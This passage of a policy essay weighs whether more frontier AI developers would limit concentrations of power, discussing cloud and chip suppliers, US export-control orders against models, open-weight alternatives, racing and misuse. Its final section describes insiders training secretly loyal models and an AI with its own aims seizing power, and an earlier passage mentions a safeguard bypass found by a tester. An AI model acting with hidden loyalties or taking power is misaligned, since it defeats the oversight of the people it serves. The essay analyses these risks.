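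More developers also make it harder for any one of them to impose conditions on customers. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. People who think Anthropic was right will not be glad that the Pentagon had another supplier, but having other suppliers would also help a journalist or a drug researcher whom one developer had turned away for a bad reason.

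But developers' decisions are not independent. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and a shared plan for responding to them (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If a law or shared standard made every developer refuse in a fifth of cases, the chance that all of them refuse would be 22.5% with five developers and still 20.1% with ten.

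Political influence depends partly on profits, which competition reduces. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research finding that companies and trade associations have an outsized influence on American politics, and that wealthy people usually get their way when they disagree with the majority. But ten developers with thinner margins could pool their money to lobby for cheap electricity or weak liability laws. Developers are more of a check on one another where their interests differ. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favour AI regulation, while a rival group with funding from OpenAI's president had raised over $100 million to oppose strict rules.

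Influence over what people read depends on how many users each developer has, so if a newcomer had 1% of users, the other five developers would still shape 99% of the answers. Control over who gets new abilities first depends only on the developers close to the leader. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and at first gave it only to a selected group. A second developer with an equally good model could have ended Anthropic's power to choose who got such abilities first, but one six months behind could not have.

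### The same suppliers

Most new developers would rent chips from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a smaller cloud company. Nvidia would probably have designed those chips, and TSMC would have made them. If six developers are split evenly among three cloud providers, each provider can cut off two of them. With twelve developers, each provider can cut off four, so the same three companies can still cut off every developer.

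Large developers reduce this danger by using several suppliers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This is harder for a new developer, which may have only one large contract and software built for one kind of chip. The danger extends to chip supply. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 2023 report that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations to companies trying to compete with it. That year, Microsoft threatened to cut off search companies that licensed its web index if they used the data to train their own AI.

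Suppliers can also influence a developer without refusing to serve it. In June 2026 a tester showed the government a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, which led to a government order against the model. The tester was reportedly Amazon, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor, but it may have acted entirely out of concern for security, and no sensible access rule would stop a supplier from reporting a security flaw.

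Supporters of an equal-access rule can reply that they want to limit what data centre owners can do, not change who the owners are. Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* calls for non-discrimination rules to replace the "arbitrary terms of service of private monopolies." A landlord who cannot evict tenants or raise one tenant's rent out of spite has less power over them, even though he still owns the building.

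This reply is right about exclusion. Under the rule, a provider could not credibly threaten to drop a developer for competing with it, so the developer would not have to plan around that threat. But the provider would still collect the rent and decide how many data centres to build and where, and it could still spend its profits on politics. A rule that relies on complaints also works badly if customers are afraid to make them. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge this risk when a business depends on the company it would be reporting.

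A duty to serve *lawful* customers also shifts some of the provider's power to whoever writes the law. Nie and colleagues object that Amazon followed Chinese censorship requirements to sell cloud services in China. An equal-access rule there would not have helped the censored customers, because Chinese law banned their material.

### The government's hold

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein describes the letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

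David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw in Fable's safeguards could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

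Commerce first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the remaining controls at the end of June. Anthropic promised to let the government test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to government priorities (Bove).

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration approved a wide release in early July.

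So the government can restrain several developers by making an example of one. Writing ten letters instead of five would take almost no extra effort. More competition may also make each developer quicker to give in. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that summer, or $180 million a day. If the order had sent a tenth of its business to rivals for 18 days, Anthropic would have lost about $320 million, not counting later losses from customers who never came back. A developer with no close rivals could have afforded to resist for longer.

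Having more developers protects users more than it protects the developers. If the government shuts down one of three equally popular developers, a third of users have to switch, compared with a tenth if there are ten developers. The government would also find it harder to keep ten companies quiet about a secret demand, and any of them might sue.

The legal basis for the June order was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who sends a question to a model never sees its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. For the order, it also cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered all foreigners. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued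 the government over the order.

A court victory would remove only one source of the government's leverage over developers. The government also buys AI, controls chip exports and can grant or withhold approvals that developers' suppliers need. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies more clearly to a model's weights than to remote use. A control on the weights would mostly affect a developer's foreign staff, which would seriously threaten any laboratory that recruits around the world.

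Organisations with very different politics object to this kind of discretion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if developers need approval before they can earn any revenue, an administration can extract concessions from them and eventually restrict speech. The Center for American Progress, on the left, points out that an administration could secretly give only one political party the newest models before an election. Having more developers would not prevent this.

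Some government power over dangerous models may still be worth having. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. After OpenAI disclosed a serious hacking incident involving two of its most advanced models, members of both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order that such systems be slowed or stopped (Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)).

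How much this concentrates power depends mostly on the limits around it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. In August the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for testing new models but kept it secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear two months later which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it. An equal-access rule would not resolve either question.

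### Alternatives behind the frontier

A developer that never reaches the frontier can still limit the leaders' power by giving their customers an alternative. Suppose a company would gain $100 from a leading model, or $80 from an open-weight model that costs $10 to run. The open-weight model would leave it $70 better off, so the leader can charge at most $30. Without that alternative or a rival at the frontier, the leader could charge up to $100.

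Open-weight models also restrain governments, which a sixth closed model would not do. Anthropic's customers lost Fable within hours of the government's letter, but such a letter cannot remove a model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Once developers publish a model's weights, they lose control of it, and export controls work only at certain chokepoints (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). American constitutional law may offer more protection. Recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models, according to Thorlin (2026, *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*).

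Narechania and Sitaraman support their doubts about open models by noting that Linux never seriously challenged Windows on personal computers and that Firefox lost most of its users after larger companies copied its features. Openness can even strengthen a dominant company. Google gives away the core of Android, app developers build for it, and Google and Apple still split the market for phone operating systems.

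Linux is a more encouraging example than they acknowledge. It runs most of the world's servers, including many in Amazon's and Google's clouds, so no company can now charge a monopoly price for a server operating system. But the cloud providers captured much of the benefit by renting out machines that run Linux. Open-weight models could similarly weaken the companies that build models and strengthen those that own chips. An equal-access rule would help here by stopping a cloud provider from favouring its own model over an open-weight one that a customer wanted to run.

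These alternatives matter less if a short lead is decisive. Open-weight models in 2026 lag by about four months on average, which is about 5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index at the usual pace of progress. If AI systems made the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader could gain 47 points in four months, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Open-weight models would then become poor substitutes for the leader's model within those four months.

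Nobody has yet shown a speed-up that large, and agents' failures at open-ended research in 2026 suggest that one was not imminent at the time. Followers would also get some of the benefit if they had capable agents of their own. A model that is a few months old will probably remain a real alternative for most commercial uses, but it would be unwise to count on that for hacking, weapons design or AI research.

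### Racing and misuse

More developers could make each one less careful, since a company that stops to test a model may lose its lead. Under the assumptions in the table, a leader that spends another six weeks on safety tests has a 54% chance of still being first with five developers, 48% with six and 29% with ten. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also finds, in a theoretical model, that extra teams can raise the risk of disaster, especially when cutting corners helps a team more than skill does.

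A sixth developer would add fairly little to this pressure, because three or five close rivals already race hard. Developers could also agree to shared testing rules, or a government could impose them. Such rules are easier to agree on and enforce among a few companies than among many, so a country with ten frontier developers would probably need a regulator more than a country with three.

More developers also mean more ways to get dangerous help. If each developer has a 5% chance in a given year of releasing a model that helps people make a certain weapon, the chance that at least one does so is 23% with five developers, 26% with six and 40% with ten. A customer whom one developer has unfairly refused can try another, but so can a criminal. Open-weight models make the problem harder to correct, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

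However, developers can check one another. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Rivals have the expertise to find flaws that a developer has missed, and good reasons to report them. If Amazon did find the weakness in Fable, that was one such check, though it also showed how a competitor's warning can give a government grounds to act against a company it dislikes. Having several developers also gives worried employees other places to work, which makes it easier for them to speak up.

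These checks seem worth having for ordinary accidents and abuses, and a handful of developers can already provide them. With three developers instead of one, outsiders can compare them. Each developer added after the fifth is another source of risk and adds less checking than the earlier ones did.

### Seizing power with AI

People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials, engineers and others to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could replace these workers and so remove that check. They describe three dangers, and having more developers would affect each differently.

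- **Personal loyalty.** A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. He would need just one willing supplier, so more developers might make this easier.
- **Secret loyalty.** An insider at a developer could train a model to serve that person while appearing to serve everyone. Rival developers could help to detect this, but every new developer is also another place where someone could try it.
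- **Exclusive access.** A small group could be the only one with AI that is outstanding at hacking, strategy or weapons design. More frontier developers would help most here, because others would have comparable systems to defend themselves with.

If attempts are rare, the total risk is roughly the number of developers × the chance that someone at each developer tries × the chance that an attempt succeeds. Doubling the number of developers therefore lowers the risk only if it more than halves the chance of success. That is plausible if rivals are weeks apart and can use their own systems in defence, but less so if the first group to reach some capability can act before the others catch up, or if one government can command all the developers.

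One reason to doubt this scenario is that an AI system can write orders and plan operations, but a coup also needs people or robots to hold buildings and arrest opponents, and robot armies don't exist yet. Another is that courts, regional governments and ordinary bureaucratic delay would still get in the way. These objections are strong in 2026, but their strength in later years depends on how much of the state's work people hand over to machines.

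A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* warns that the plotters might lose control of their own AI. They would have to trust it to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so an AI with its own aims could take power instead. If so, giving several groups equally strong systems would offer less protection than it seems, because each group might be unable to control its own.

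Most of the remedies that Davidson and his co-authors favour do not depend on the number of companies. They include rules on how officials may use AI, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of powerful systems. Giving courts, legislatures and opposition parties access to the same models as the president's staff might do more to prevent a coup than adding a sixth company whose models the president could also command.
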